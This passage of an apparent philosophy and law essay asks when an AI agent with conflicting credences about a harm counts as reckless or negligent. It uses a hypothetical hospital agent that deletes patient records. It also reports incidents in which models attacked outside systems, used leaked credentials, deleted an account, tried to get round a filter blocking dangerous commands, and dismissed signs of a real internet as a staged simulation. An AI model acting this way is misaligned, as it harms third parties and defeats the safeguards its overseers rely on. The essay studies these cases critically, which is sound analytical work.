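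Holly Smith describes a more ordinary case in "Culpable Ignorance" (1983). A doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen, which damages the baby's eyes. He doesn't know this can happen, but he would have known if he had read a recent medical journal. If he is to blame, it seems to be because he didn't keep up with his reading.

Zimmerman argues that tracing leads much further back than people expect. The doctor is to blame for the injury only if he is to blame for his ignorance. He can't choose what to know, so he can be to blame for his ignorance only because of something earlier, such as leaving the journal unread. But he is to blame for that only if he knew at the time that it was wrong, or was to blame for not knowing. If he didn't know, we have to look for a still earlier choice, and the same question arises about that one.

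The search must end, because a person's past is finite. It ends either with a choice the person knew was wrong or with ignorance that wasn't their fault. Zimmerman thinks it often ends with blameless ignorance, and that people are therefore to blame for far less than we usually suppose. Most doctors who neglect their journals, for example, never think "I am now doing something wrong", because they are tired and mean to catch up at the weekend.

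Even when the search finds a knowing choice, it may be a minor one. Suppose the doctor did realise that he ought to read the journal, and that skipping one issue had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading him to injure a patient. He knowingly took only that small chance, so it would be odd to blame him as much as a doctor who gave the oxygen knowing that it would probably damage the baby's eyes. In other cases, Manuel Vargas argues in "The Trouble with Tracing" (2005), the person could not reasonably have foreseen at any earlier point that their choices would lead to this kind of harm.

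William FitzPatrick tries to stop the regress sooner. He thinks people can be blameworthy for ignorance that results from laziness, arrogance or a similar vice if they could reasonably have been expected to do better, even if they didn't know at the time that they were doing wrong. Levy replies that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could see a reason to do, given what they already believed. If nothing the doctor believed gave him a reason to open the journal, he would have opened it only by luck.

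Levy's reply is less persuasive about doctors than about people who grow up with false beliefs that everyone around them shares. A doctor normally believes that medicine changes and that out-of-date treatment can hurt people, so he has a reason to read the journal even when those beliefs aren't on his mind. Whether that is enough to blame him depends, again, on whether a stored belief can count as awareness.

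Criminal law avoids most of the regress because liability seldom depends on why the defendant was unaware of the risk. Apart from the rule about drunkenness, the test in *R v G* depends on what the defendant was aware of when they acted. Where the law punishes negligence, the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the defendant had earlier chosen not to know.

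## Which of the conflicting credences could ground culpability?

An agent with two conflicting credences in the same harm looks reckless if we go by one and at most negligent if we go by the other. There are at least six ways to choose between them. The strongest case is for judging recklessness by the credence that guided the act, while negligence is better judged by the credence the agent would have reached by asking itself.

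Suppose that software can be culpable and that experiments have settled what the hospital agent's two figures are. The 60% is a credence of the agent that deleted the volume, and it guides the agent's answers when someone asks about the records. The 2% guided the clean-up, and the agent sincerely wrote it down. The agent values the records at the full 100 units, so it should delete only if its credence that the records would be lost is below 5%.

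| Which credence counts | Figure | Verdict on the deletion | Who holds the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated credence | 2% | Not reckless | Anthropic implied it in July 2026, then withdrew it |
| The acting credence | 2% | Not reckless | Elga and Rayo's rule for rational choice and Zimmerman's theory of blame point to it |
| The one it would have reached by asking itself | 60% | Reckless | Glanville Williams came close to it |
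| Any credence stored in it | 60% | Reckless | Stalnaker held a version about belief, and Lewis one about knowledge; the step to blame is new |
| An average | 31% with equal weights | Reckless | Constructed for comparison |
| None | None | At most negligent | Constructed from a strict reading of "consciously disregards" |

### What the agent wrote and what it acted on

The stated credence is the only one the agent has presented as its own, and other people rely on it. An engineer who reads "2%" in the log and lets the agent continue may have no other evidence to rely on. Anthropic relied on the same kind of evidence in July.

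But if the stated credence decided the matter, an agent could clear itself by writing a low number. In a version of the hospital case where the agent acts on 60% and values the records at only 8 units, it would still count as not reckless because it writes 2%. A cautious agent that wrote "this will probably destroy data" before every command would count as reckless each time.

Even a sincerely stated credence may not be the one that guided a choice. Elga and Rayo discuss Eric Schwitzgebel's example of Juliet, who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that the races are equally intelligent. When she is hiring, though, Black applicants don't strike her as the brightest, even when they are. If she turns a good one down, we can't tell from her sincere opinion what guided her. A stated credence is evidence about a choice, and sometimes good evidence, but we are looking for fault in the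 choice itself.

Elga and Rayo's rule supports the acting credence, because it judges an act by the credences on the row that applies when the agent acts. The rule is about rationality, but it extends naturally to blame. The hospital agent was acting on a credence of 2%, so it expected to gain 3 units and saw no serious risk that it could disregard. Similarly, if Serena, the tennis player in Greco's example, drove a ball at a line judge, we would assess her by how she played the shot and not by her muddled account of it afterwards.

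An agent may talk itself out of its doubts, so that its credence in harm is low by the time it acts. Clifford's shipowner did this, and sincerely believed that his ship was safe when it sailed. If only the credence at the moment of acting counts, anyone who can suppress a doubt before acting escapes the charge of recklessness.

A defender of the acting credence can reply by applying the same test to earlier choices. Suppose that at nine o'clock the hospital agent put the risk at 60%, saw that it could check the volume, and decided to continue without checking. Its acting credence in that choice was 60%, so it was reckless about the records at nine, even if it had reasoned its way down to 2% by noon, when it ran the command. If the agent never made such a choice, it was not reckless earlier.

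### What it could have brought to mind

Williams thought that knowledge of a risk includes whatever a person can call to mind almost at will. The hospital agent could have reached a credence of 60% by asking itself one question, and even a credence of 2% was high enough to make that question worth asking.

To see why, suppose the agent's 2% is the average of the credences it might hold after a moment's thought. Then it can give at most a 1 in 30 chance to ending up at 60%, since a thirtieth of 60% is already 2%. If it did end up there, it would leave the volume alone and avoid an expected loss of 55 units. So

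value of asking ≤ 1/30 × 55 ≈ 1.8 units

This is almost the 1.9 units that a fully reliable check would be worth, and the agent would use far less than that to ask itself a question. Only an agent that was sure it wouldn't change its mind would see no point in asking.

However, there may be no single credence that an agent "would have reached". Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people who hear the puzzle know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but they need time to think of it, and some give up. The result depends on how long the person thinks and, as with Jack and his neighbour, on how the question is worded. Anthropic's models were just as sensitive to wording.

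If we settled on the question a careful agent would have asked and the time it would have spent on it, we would be applying the standard for negligence, not recklessness.

A question from someone else may also elicit a credence that the agent's own question would not. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the software maintainer separately from its task, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. During Anthropic's incident, the same model asked itself while working whether it was in a simulation, and decided that it probably was.

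On a more demanding view, an agent is answerable for any credence stored anywhere in it. The hospital agent had the information it needed to spare the records, and it seems wrong that storing the information badly should excuse it. Lewis and Stalnaker accepted similar principles for knowledge and belief, but did not propose them as tests of blame.

A split-brain patient shows what is wrong with basing culpability on a credence that the agent has but cannot use in the act being judged. In a case from Thomas Nagel that Elga and Rayo retell, the patient sees a chicken in the left half of his visual field and a shovel in the right half. When asked what the picture was, he says a shovel. When asked to hand over something similar, he picks up a toy chicken. Suppose the picture on the left had instead been a warning that the stove was hot, and he told a child it was cold. He would have had the information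 from the warning but been unable to use it to answer the child.

The view would also convict almost everyone. Take a perfectly safe deletion, and suppose that each condition in which researchers might test an agent has an independent 5% chance of producing a credence above the danger threshold. The chance that at least one of *n* conditions does so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 64% for 20 conditions and 92% for 50. Language models have learned from a great deal of cautious writing, so some prompt will probably make almost any command look dangerous. And it is unclear why only the high credences should count. The hospital agent also stored a credence of 2%, and nobody would say that a low credence somewhere in an agent is enough to clear it.

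### Averaging, and refusing to choose

Combining the two figures has some appeal when nobody knows which to trust. Liu and colleagues found that a weighted average of a probe's and a model's probabilities was often more accurate than the probe alone. In the hospital case, let *w* be the weight on the 60% reading. The average is above the 5% threshold when

0.60*w* + 0.02(1 − *w*) > 0.05

0.58*w* > 0.03

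*w* > 0.052

A weight of about 5.2% on the higher reading is therefore enough to make the agent reckless. This weight is small because the threshold is close to 2%. If losing the records were only 10 units bad, the threshold would be 50%, and the agent would be reckless only if the higher reading had a weight of at least about 83%.

The result also depends on the method of averaging, and an agent's guilt shouldn't depend on which formula an investigator prefers. Statisticians sometimes average log odds instead of probabilities. By that method, the higher reading needs a weight of about 22% to push the average past 5%. If the higher reading has a weight of 10%, the ordinary average is 7.8%, which makes the deletion reckless, but the log-odds average is 3%, which doesn't.

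More seriously, the agent may never have acted on any average. A credence of 31% would lead it to leave the volume alone during the clean-up and to say "about one in three" when asked. Instead, it deletes the volume during the clean-up and says 60% when asked. Elga and Rayo make the same point about their witness, who would hesitate over both the line-up and the sketch if she were simply unsure about the beard.

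An average can still help an engineer decide whether to stop the agent, because the engineer wants the best estimate of what will happen to the records. But a more accurate estimate of the danger doesn't establish what the agent foresaw.

The remaining option is to deny that either credence can make a divided agent reckless. To disregard a risk consciously, an agent has to be aware of it and take it. The agent was aware of the risk on the row with 60%, where it deleted nothing, but saw no serious risk on the row with 2%, where it deleted the volume. Since no single point of view included both the awareness and the act, we can say at most that the agent should have connected them.

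That argument is sound for the hospital agent as described, but it can't cover all divided agents. If the theory of fragmented belief is right, most people are divided about many things, and some of them are plainly reckless. A driver may have mistaken beliefs about Princeton's streets, and even two incompatible views about whether his insurance covers the car, and still know that he is speeding past a school. Division counts against culpability only if it separates the agent's awareness of the specific risk from the specific act, and whether it did so depends on the acting credence.

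### A warning that changed nothing

Suppose researchers replay the clean-up many times, lower the 60% reading to 2%, and find that the agent deletes the volume just as often. The agent may still have disregarded the warning, because an agent that understood it perfectly and didn't care would behave the same way. Similarly, a landlord who reads that his tenant's boiler is leaking carbon monoxide and does nothing has certainly disregarded the report, even though he would have done nothing without it.

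To tell the two apart, researchers could raise the reading. An agent that values the records at 8 units will delete only while its credence is below 5/8, or 62.5%, so raising the reading from 60% to 70% should stop it. If it values them at 3 units, even certainty won't stop it. In that case, researchers could tell it that its notes for the job are on the same volume. An indifferent agent that knows the risk will then spare the volume to protect its notes, while an agent whose warning state has no connection to the clean-up will still delete it. The test is imperfect because mentioning the notes might itself make the agent think about backups.

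If the state had no connection to the agent's choice, the agent did not disregard it. The agent could still be negligent.

If the state influenced the act but was outweighed by something else, there may be no need to talk about fragments. Suppose the agent slows down, runs an extra check that settles nothing, and then deletes the volume because it wants to finish. It had one credence, 60%, and was reckless in the ordinary sense because it gave that credence too little weight. Anthropic guesses that in the search for a missing credential, the model's drive to please the user outweighed its sense of risk. If that is right, that case is also one of ordinary recklessness.

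But some influence isn't enough. Lowering the reading might make the agent only slightly less careful, because the state had been raising its acting credence from 1% to 2%. In that case the warning had an effect, but the agent was never acting on a credence above 5%.

An agent that acts despite a warning may still believe the warning or may have argued itself out of it, and these cases are also easy to confuse. In one of AISI's replays, Mythos 5 was about to post hidden instructions in a public discussion. It noticed that a real user was active there and told itself to be careful, but then reasoned that the discussion was "presumably staged". Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about real-world harm in only 11 to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model, and such reasoning often came with a claim that the people or systems were simulated. If an agent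 believes its own dismissal, its acting credence that the harm is real has fallen. The choice to assess for culpability is then the one it made while it was still in doubt.

### The verdicts on three models

To apply the six views to Anthropic's incidents, we need a threshold. Suppose harming a real outsider is 100 times as bad as failing an exercise. Then going ahead is justified only if the chance of harming an outsider is below 1%.

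| Which credence counts | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated credence | Reckless early on, not when it published | Reckless | Not reckless |
| The acting credence | Reckless early on; later unsettled | Probably not reckless | Not reckless |
| The one it would have reached by asking itself | Reckless early on, not when it published | Reckless | Not reckless, because it did ask |
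| Any credence stored in it | Reckless | Reckless | Reckless for one stretch |
| An average | No suitable figures | Reckless | No suitable figures |
| None | At most negligent | At most negligent | At most negligent |

The views agree most about the research model. Its answers mostly matched its reasoning, and clear evidence that the internet was real kept it from attacking. It also spent about 50,000 tokens on the right question. But it weighed the evidence badly, which looks like negligence. Only the view that any stored credence counts gives a different result, because Anthropic's tools suggested that for one stretch the model kept producing reasons to continue after establishing that its internet access was real.

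Asking the research model whether it had been fair to the evidence could have helped it. Greco distinguishes evidence about the world from evidence about what one's evidence supports. When Anthropic told the model that it had been explaining away signs of a real internet, and asked whether that was biased, it conceded at least part of the charge every time. In 60% of answers it conceded all of it, and in 28% it also changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real. The question was leading, and an agreeable model might concede too much. Even so, asking about the internet and asking about the model's fairness seem to have drawn different credences from the same agent.

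Whether Opus 4.7 was culpable depends on whether we judge it by the credence it stated when asked or the one it had while working. It told Anthropic that there was a 25% chance that its target was a real company with no connection to the exercise. At that credence, an attack would be justified only if harming such a company were less than four times as bad as failing the exercise. Judged by the credence it stated, the model was reckless to download users' email addresses and delete an account.

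While it was working, however, the model hardly ever questioned its permission, and it usually stopped when it saw signs that it had none. It was probably acting as if permission were settled, in which case it was negligent for not checking. The belief that matters for recklessness is also the one about permission, since professional testers attack real systems every day with their owners' consent. Anthropic instead calls the attack reckless because the model believed that the system was real. The replays don't quite rule out that the model was reckless about permission. An agent that put the chance of having no permission at 25%, and thought an unauthorised attack only twice as bad as failing, would also go ahead at first and stop when it read a clear prohibition.

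Mythos 5 is the hardest of the three cases. We can't average its readings, because most of them are not credences. By the time it published its software, almost none of its answers acknowledged that harm was possible, so it looks innocent at that point if we judge it by what it said or would have said. The software then reached 15 outside systems, and the model used leaked credentials to get into a security company's live database.

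Mythos 5's behaviour elsewhere suggests it may have cared too little. Järviniemi and colleagues ran models through 100 simulated security exercises, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, more often than any other model. When it didn't, its chain of thought mainly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to get an email account. When Opus 5 didn't, it mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with a filter that blocked dangerous commands. In this small set of tests, Mythos 5 often tried to get round the blocks, whereas Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone.

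A model that was convinced the outsiders were simulated would also stop only for practical obstacles, so we can't infer from this what its acting credence was when it published. Its earlier choice is clearer evidence. At action 81, Mythos 5 wrote that a registration page "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it wrote that uploading its package to the real site would be wrong, then that it was "fairly confident" the internet was simulated. It kept looking for email accounts and a phone number that would let it register.

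A demolition contractor who is only fairly confident that a building is empty has to go in and look before setting the charges. Mythos 5 never ran a systematic test, which Anthropic itself calls negligent. But if "fairly confident" describes the credence it was acting on, "negligent" is too mild. In that case, the model had a serious doubt when it adopted the plan, knew what would happen if the doubt was right, and went ahead anyway. This supports the verdict that it was reckless in adopting the plan, whatever it believed 1,300 actions later.

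### Does it matter why the credences stay apart?

There are several possible reasons why the hospital agent's 60% credence didn't affect the clean-up. Perhaps, 900 actions earlier, the agent read a warning that the backups had failed, and a later compaction left the warning out of the summary. This would be a case of limited access, like Greco's juror. If the agent had no reason to suspect that the summary was incomplete, it is hardly to blame. But if it wrote the summary itself and left out the one fact that would have stopped the clean-up, we should ask why.

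The division looks worse if the pull of the task is what keeps it in place. Greco discusses a rule about evidence, with examples from Bernhard Salow, that helps to detect this. An investigation can support a hypothesis only if a different result would have counted against it. For an agent about to examine a security certificate,

credence now = (chance it looks fake × credence if it looks fake) + (chance it looks genuine × credence if it looks genuine)

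If the agent is 90% sure that it is in a simulation, and a fake certificate would make it 95% sure, then a genuine one must leave it less than 90% sure. Salow calls an inquiry that breaks this rule a "no-lose investigation". Mythos 5 seems to have conducted one. It took a range of genuine internet domains as a sign of a very elaborate simulation, and when real security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors. Poor access to evidence should produce mistakes in both directions, unless the agent happens to lack evidence on only one side.

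Wilful blindness requires deliberate steps, and the pull of a task may lead an agent into a one-sided reading without the agent choosing it. The pull therefore doesn't justify treating a 2% acting credence as a 60% one, but it does give us a reason to search the earlier record for a moment when the agent suspected the danger and chose not to look. If the hospital agent found a folder called "patients" and didn't open it because doing so might end the job, that choice was reckless.

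Operators can also strengthen the pull. The research model readily gave up when it could do so without penalty, but it had no such option in the real run, so it deserves less blame for continuing, just as we blame an employee less if the company has made it impossible to refuse a job.

Training is a more general but less convincing excuse. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. There were weak signs that these exercises made the model lazy, and staff found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises, a decision in which the model had no say, was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's bad behaviour.

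But everything an AI agent values or believes comes from its training, its instructions or its experience since. If agents were excused for whatever their training produced, none could be culpable for anything, and we have assumed that some can be. People don't choose their upbringing either, but a man who grew up thinking that speed limits didn't apply to him is still reckless if he sees children in the road and doesn't slow down.

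The excuse is better if it covers only agents whose training left them unable to use what they know. Training might leave an agent able to describe a risk when asked but unable to use that knowledge while working, which would put it in the position of the split-brain patient. Training might instead leave an agent with too little concern for strangers. The narrower excuse would not cover that agent, because it acts from the bad trait. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a gap in Mythos 5's training between direct questions and long tasks, which could have had either effect.

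Anthropic's reminders about which systems were in bounds usually stopped Mythos 5 from going out of bounds when it had just read them, but less often a few turns later. The model could evidently use such information while working, so the connection between the information and its actions was weak but not missing. A weak connection is a reason to blame the agent less, but not to excuse it altogether, especially if it could have reminded itself.

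### The price of going by the acting credence

Judged by the credence it acted on, the hospital agent was not reckless when it deleted the volume. It was fairly seriously negligent, because one simple question would have revealed the 60% credence. If it made an earlier choice based on that 60% credence, it was reckless then. The view that no divided agent can be reckless is right about the deletion, but only because the 60% credence played no part in it.

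One drawback of this position is that it is hard to apply. An investigator can read what an agent wrote, but to find the acting credence they have to rule out a lack of concern, which they can rarely do from a log alone. One agent might be reckless and another not, even if both wrote the same 2%, ran the same command and destroyed the same records.

The other drawback is moral. An agent that considers the patients, puts the risk at 60% and deletes the volume is reckless, while one that never thinks of them is only negligent, although it may care about them even less. Crosby made the same objection to *R v G*. Anyone who finds that objection decisive should follow Duff and judge agents by the indifference their failures reveal. The conflict between the credences would then matter only as evidence of how much the agent cared.

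## Who can be said to have known, the agent or the company behind it?

The verdicts on the hospital agent and Anthropic's models rest on the assumption that software can be culpable. Courts don't make that assumption, so if the hospital lost its patient records, they would look at the hospital, the developer and their staff. The agent's conflicting credences could still matter as evidence of what those people knew or should have known. A company doesn't foresee a harm merely because a state inside its model tracked the danger. But it can be reckless if someone there noticed that state and ignored it, and negligent if detecting it would have been easy and nobody tried.

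### Objective standards for people and firms

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ayres and Balkin argue that current AI agents don't have intentions in the way people do. Many laws make liability depend on what the party that caused the harm intended or knew. If courts look for intent or knowledge in software and find neither, they may hold nobody liable.

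Ayres and Balkin would instead hold the people and organisations that design, deploy and use an agent to objective standards, which depend on how someone behaved rather than what they were thinking. A court can presume that people intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. It can also require reasonable care, or impose strict liability, which applies regardless of fault.

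They also consider the purpose of mental-state requirements. An American public figure who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule protects people who might otherwise be afraid to discuss public affairs. A language model can't be frightened into silence, so nothing is lost by denying it that protection.

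On this approach, a court could set aside the hospital agent's state of mind and consider whether a careful company would have let it delete volumes without confirmation. The PocketOS deletion suggests that it would not have. The 60% reading might still help the patients' case as evidence that a safer design was possible, such as one that paused the agent whenever the probe's reading was high.

The argument is strongest where the law aims to compensate victims or make firms more careful, and weaker where the law grades wrongdoing. If two companies cause identical losses, but one had no warning and the other overrode dozens, most people would want to punish the second more severely. To do that, a court still has to consider somebody's state of mind. Ayres and Balkin's point about libel doesn't remove that need, because an engineer, unlike a model, can be frightened of prosecution and deserves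 whatever protection the law gives people.

### Mental states as legal tools

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think that people who deny that AI systems can have legal intentions misunderstand the law more than they misunderstand the systems. Courts have never been able to observe what people think. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. American statutes also allow software to form contracts without human review at the time, and the intention comes from the decision to use the software for that purpose. Courts also convict companies of crimes that require a mental state, even though companies have no minds.

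Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, so an AI system's conduct should be treated as intentional if that would serve the purpose of the particular rule. They treat legal personhood as a separate question, and think the system should not be a legal person with rights. Responsibility would fall on the people or companies for whom the system acts. In practice this is closer to Ayres and Balkin's approach than it sounds, because humans pay under both. But a court that followed Gervais and Nay could treat an agent's act as deliberate, not only as the output of a defective product.

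They support their view with an experiment in which an AI agent had to build a working web server with a login system. They sabotaged the work over 50 trials with missing software, permission errors, conflicting settings and corrupted files. The agent finished more often when all four problems occurred together than when the obstacles were mild, apparently because it then abandoned its first approach. It sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal and almost never simply repeated a command that had failed, and courts infer purpose from this kind of persistence in people.

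But an agent can pursue a goal without foreseeing the risks. An agent that tries five ways of deleting a volume has deletion as its goal in every sense that matters to Gervais and Nay, but its persistence is no evidence of whether it registered a risk to the records. Functional evidence of recklessness would have to show that the agent's conduct responds to risk, for instance that it takes more care when the backups have failed than when they have worked.

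A functional approach also doesn't settle which of two conflicting credences to use. *Lucy v. Zehmer* suggests the stated one, because the engineer who read "2%" in the log was entitled to rely on it. A criminal court infers a state of mind from everything the defendant did, which suggests using the credence the agent acted on. In the hospital case both are 2%, but an agent that wrote 2% and acted on 60% would have one state of mind in contract law and another in criminal law. Gervais and Nay could accept this, since on their view a legal state of mind is relative to the rule being applied.

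*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents and requiring developers to build agents that refuse to break the law. It focuses on future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, especially those working in government. Holding an agent's human principals liable works badly in government because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. The paper compares the proposed change to the invention of corporate personhood.

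Lawmakers would find it hard to give an agent a duty not to destroy records recklessly without first deciding what counts as its awareness of a risk. They could instead forbid deletions that the available evidence shows to be dangerous, which is close to a negligence standard. An agent with fragmented beliefs could still break such a rule while trying to obey it, because it would judge each deletion by whatever information it was using at the time.

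### Whom do people blame?

Jurors will bring their own views about whether an AI system can know things. In Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), 347 participants considered an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new type of fertiliser. Each participant judged one version of the system, and the versions differed in computational ability. The researchers measured how far participants thought the system knew of a substantial risk, and how much they blamed the system and its user.

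People were willing to blame the system. How much they blamed it depended strongly on whether they thought it had been reckless, which depended on how capable they thought its "mind" was. The results also suggest that people shift blame from the human user to the system as it becomes more sophisticated.

The experimenters varied only the system's abilities, so the link between recklessness and blame may run in either direction. Someone who already wants to blame a system may credit it with knowledge to justify the blame. What people say about a system is also not evidence that it was aware of anything. The shift in blame still matters, because a company that describes its agent as thoughtful and aware could lead a jury to blame the agent, which cannot pay damages. But Kneer and Stuart asked about the system's user, and people may be less forgiving of the developer who gave the system its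 abilities.

### Knowledge spread across a company

The law's closest precedent for a divided mind is a company in which different people know different things. In one case, James McDonough withdrew cash from a branch of the Bank of New England on 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984. Each time, he handed a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000. The bank did not report these withdrawals, although banks had to report any cash withdrawal above $10,000. Failing to report was a crime only if it was wilful, which required the bank to know about the duty.

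In *United States v. Bank of New England*, the trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what all its employees knew through their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. Lawyers call this the collective knowledge doctrine. The bank objected that it allowed a jury to convict a company for poor internal communication, which is only negligence. The appeal court disagreed. Judge Bownes (1987) reasoned that large companies divide up information along with the work, and should not be able to plead innocence because no single employee had put the information together.

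The case supports adding up employees' knowledge less strongly than its language suggests. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". The jury could therefore have found that the bank knew without combining what different employees knew. Combining their knowledge also could not prove that the bank had acted wilfully. For that, the jury needed either an employee who had wilfully failed to report or "flagrant organizational indifference". The jury acquitted both head tellers of helping the bank to commit the offence, so it may have relied on organizational indifference.

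Most federal appeal courts have kept to an older rule, according to Diamantis's *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (2019). They attribute an employee's state of mind to the company, but the prosecution must find one employee who had all the necessary knowledge. The law firm Covington describes a company that makes a false statement to the government when the relevant knowledge is split between two employees. Neither knowingly lies, so the company may not be guilty under the older rule. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) reports that the collective knowledge doctrine appears only sporadically in decided cases. According to Diamantis's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, scepticism is widespread because the doctrine seems to attribute too much knowledge to companies.

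Diamantis thinks both rules confuse information with knowledge. Suppose someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asks whether you have at least five dollars. You have all the information you need, but you don't know the answer until you add the amounts and get $4.94. Diamantis proposes two factors for deciding whether a company should count as knowing what its information implies. One is effort, meaning how hard it would have been for the company to bring the information together. The other is obviousness, meaning how well similar companies would have done with the same information.

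The essay *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* proposes a narrower solution, drawing on the study of how large organisations regulate themselves. It would apply the collective knowledge doctrine only to companies whose internal controls have become too weak to do what the law requires.

### How far is a model like a company?

A test of what a divided agent knew can be too lenient or too strict, as can a test of what a company knew. If a company counts as knowing only what a single employee knows, it can protect itself by dividing the information among its employees. If it counts as knowing everything that can be pieced together from its files, it will be guilty of a great deal that nobody could have noticed. Similarly, an agent judged only by its acting credence can benefit from being badly organised, while an agent judged by every credence stored in it will nearly always be guilty.

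Diamantis's two factors, effort and obviousness, can also be applied to the hospital agent. Little effort was needed, since one question would have been enough, and the risk was obvious, since a fresh copy of the same model put it at 60% from the same evidence. By this test the agent "knew" of the risk, although it acted on a figure of 2%. But we normally use effort and obviousness to decide whether someone was negligent. Calling the result knowledge may be acceptable for a company, where the aim is partly to make firms manage information better. It is harder to accept for an agent whose own choice is supposed to be the basis for blame.

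The comparison also fails because the bank's employees knew compatible facts, whereas the agent's credences conflict. Three partial facts about a reporting rule can be combined into the full rule, but credences of 2% and 60% can't be combined in this way. The doctrine avoids such conflicts because it counts only knowledge, which excludes false beliefs. If one teller knows that a withdrawal is reportable and another is sure that it isn't, the court can count the first and ignore the second. It can't do that with two credences, because what happens to the records doesn't make a credence of 60% true or false.

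Employees can also talk to each other, and their employer can make them do so. A bank that hears about suspicious withdrawals can appoint someone to collect the reports. The hospital agent can write itself a reminder, but it can't change how its own network stores and retrieves information, whereas its developer can do so through training. So if the fault lies in poor internal organisation, as it supposedly did at the bank, the developer is the natural one to blame.

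The doctrine attributed to the bank only what employees knew within the scope of their jobs, not everything they had ever read. A similar restriction would be worth applying to models. It would count states that the agent formed from evidence in the task at hand and exclude the general cautiousness it had absorbed from human writing. That would prevent many of the false convictions that come from testing an agent under dozens of prompts.

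It is also unclear whether the agent's own "knowledge" should count toward the company's total, since the doctrine covers employees and software is not an employee. If courts extended it to AI agents, the hospital would count as knowing about a 60% risk that no human there had heard of. The law similarly treats an employer as knowing what a clerk knew but didn't report, but the employer could have asked the clerk. Extending the doctrine would be fair to the hospital only to the extent that it could have got the 60% estimate by asking the agent.

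### When does a warning become a company's own foresight?

The answer depends mostly on how far the warning travelled.

| What happened to the warning | The hospital case | Likely fault in the company |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have read it | No existing tool can detect the state | None for missing the warning |
| Someone could have read it, but nobody did | A suitable probe exists, but nobody runs it | Negligence, if running it would have been cheap and useful |
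| A system logged it and nobody acted on it | The probe writes "60%" to a file before the deletion | Recklessness, if someone responsible knew what the file showed; otherwise negligence at most |
| The company published it | The developer reports that such agents sometimes delete data despite internal signs of danger | Recklessness about that kind of harm, if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable |

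An internal state that no one can read can't help anyone foresee trouble. The company may still have had other reasons to expect it, such as earlier accidents. Researchers also keep making more states readable, so a company that had no way to detect a warning in 2023 may have had several ways by 2026.

Diamantis's factors fit well when a tool exists but nobody has used it. The developer has the model's weights and may be able to run a probe on every command at little expense, but this may be impossible for the hospital, which probably receives only text from the developer's servers. The hospital can reasonably take other precautions, such as keeping backups elsewhere and requiring a person to approve deletions. Nobody can be at fault for neglecting a tool, though, unless it is informative. A probe that mostly responds to the word "delete" would not have given the hospital a useful warning.

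A logged warning seems more damning, but even there a company needs to have known what the log meant. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a developer's monitor flags 10,000 deletions a month and that 100 of them destroy data the customer needed. Each flag then indicates a 1% risk, well below the 5% at which deleting stops being worthwhile in the storage volume case. Checking first would still be better if it were cheap enough. With the values in that case, a reliable check gains

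0.01 × (100 − 5) = 0.95 units

for each flagged deletion. If a check costs 2 units, the developer can justify letting the deletions go ahead. If it costs 0.1, the developer is giving up about 8,500 units a month by doing nothing, nearly all of it in the form of losses to customers.

An engineer who has seen these figures knows that about a hundred deletions will go wrong, though not which ones. That is enough to count as awareness of a risk, just as a roofer who throws tiles into the street is aware of the risk without knowing which passer-by he will hit. Whether the engineer is reckless then depends on whether the risk was justified, and so on how burdensome the check would have been.

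A published warning is the clearest proof that a company foresaw a kind of harm. Anthropic, for example, has stated that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. Such a warning also lets customers foresee the harm and gives them a chance to protect themselves, which can reduce the developer's fault. A hospital that read the warning and then gave the agent unrestricted access to the only copy of its records would struggle to argue that their loss was unforeseeable.

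A company can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing a particular instance of it. In a Florida lawsuit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Not knowing the plan is a good answer to a complaint that OpenAI failed to warn someone about it, because nobody can warn of a plan they don't know about. It is a weaker answer to a complaint about design, which may succeed if it was foreseeable that some users would turn to a chatbot for help with violence.

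The collective knowledge doctrine would not help when the relevant knowledge is split between different companies, because the trial judge's instruction in the bank case added up knowledge only within a single company. In the hospital case, the developer might have the 60% reading without knowing that the volume matters to patients, while the hospital knows how important the records are but has seen only "2%". Neither company knows enough to stop the deletion. A duty on the developer to pass serious warnings on to its customers would work better than treating either company as if it had already known.

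### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that the company's automated moderation system scored every message and image for signs of self-harm while the chatbot kept talking to their son and at times encouraged him.

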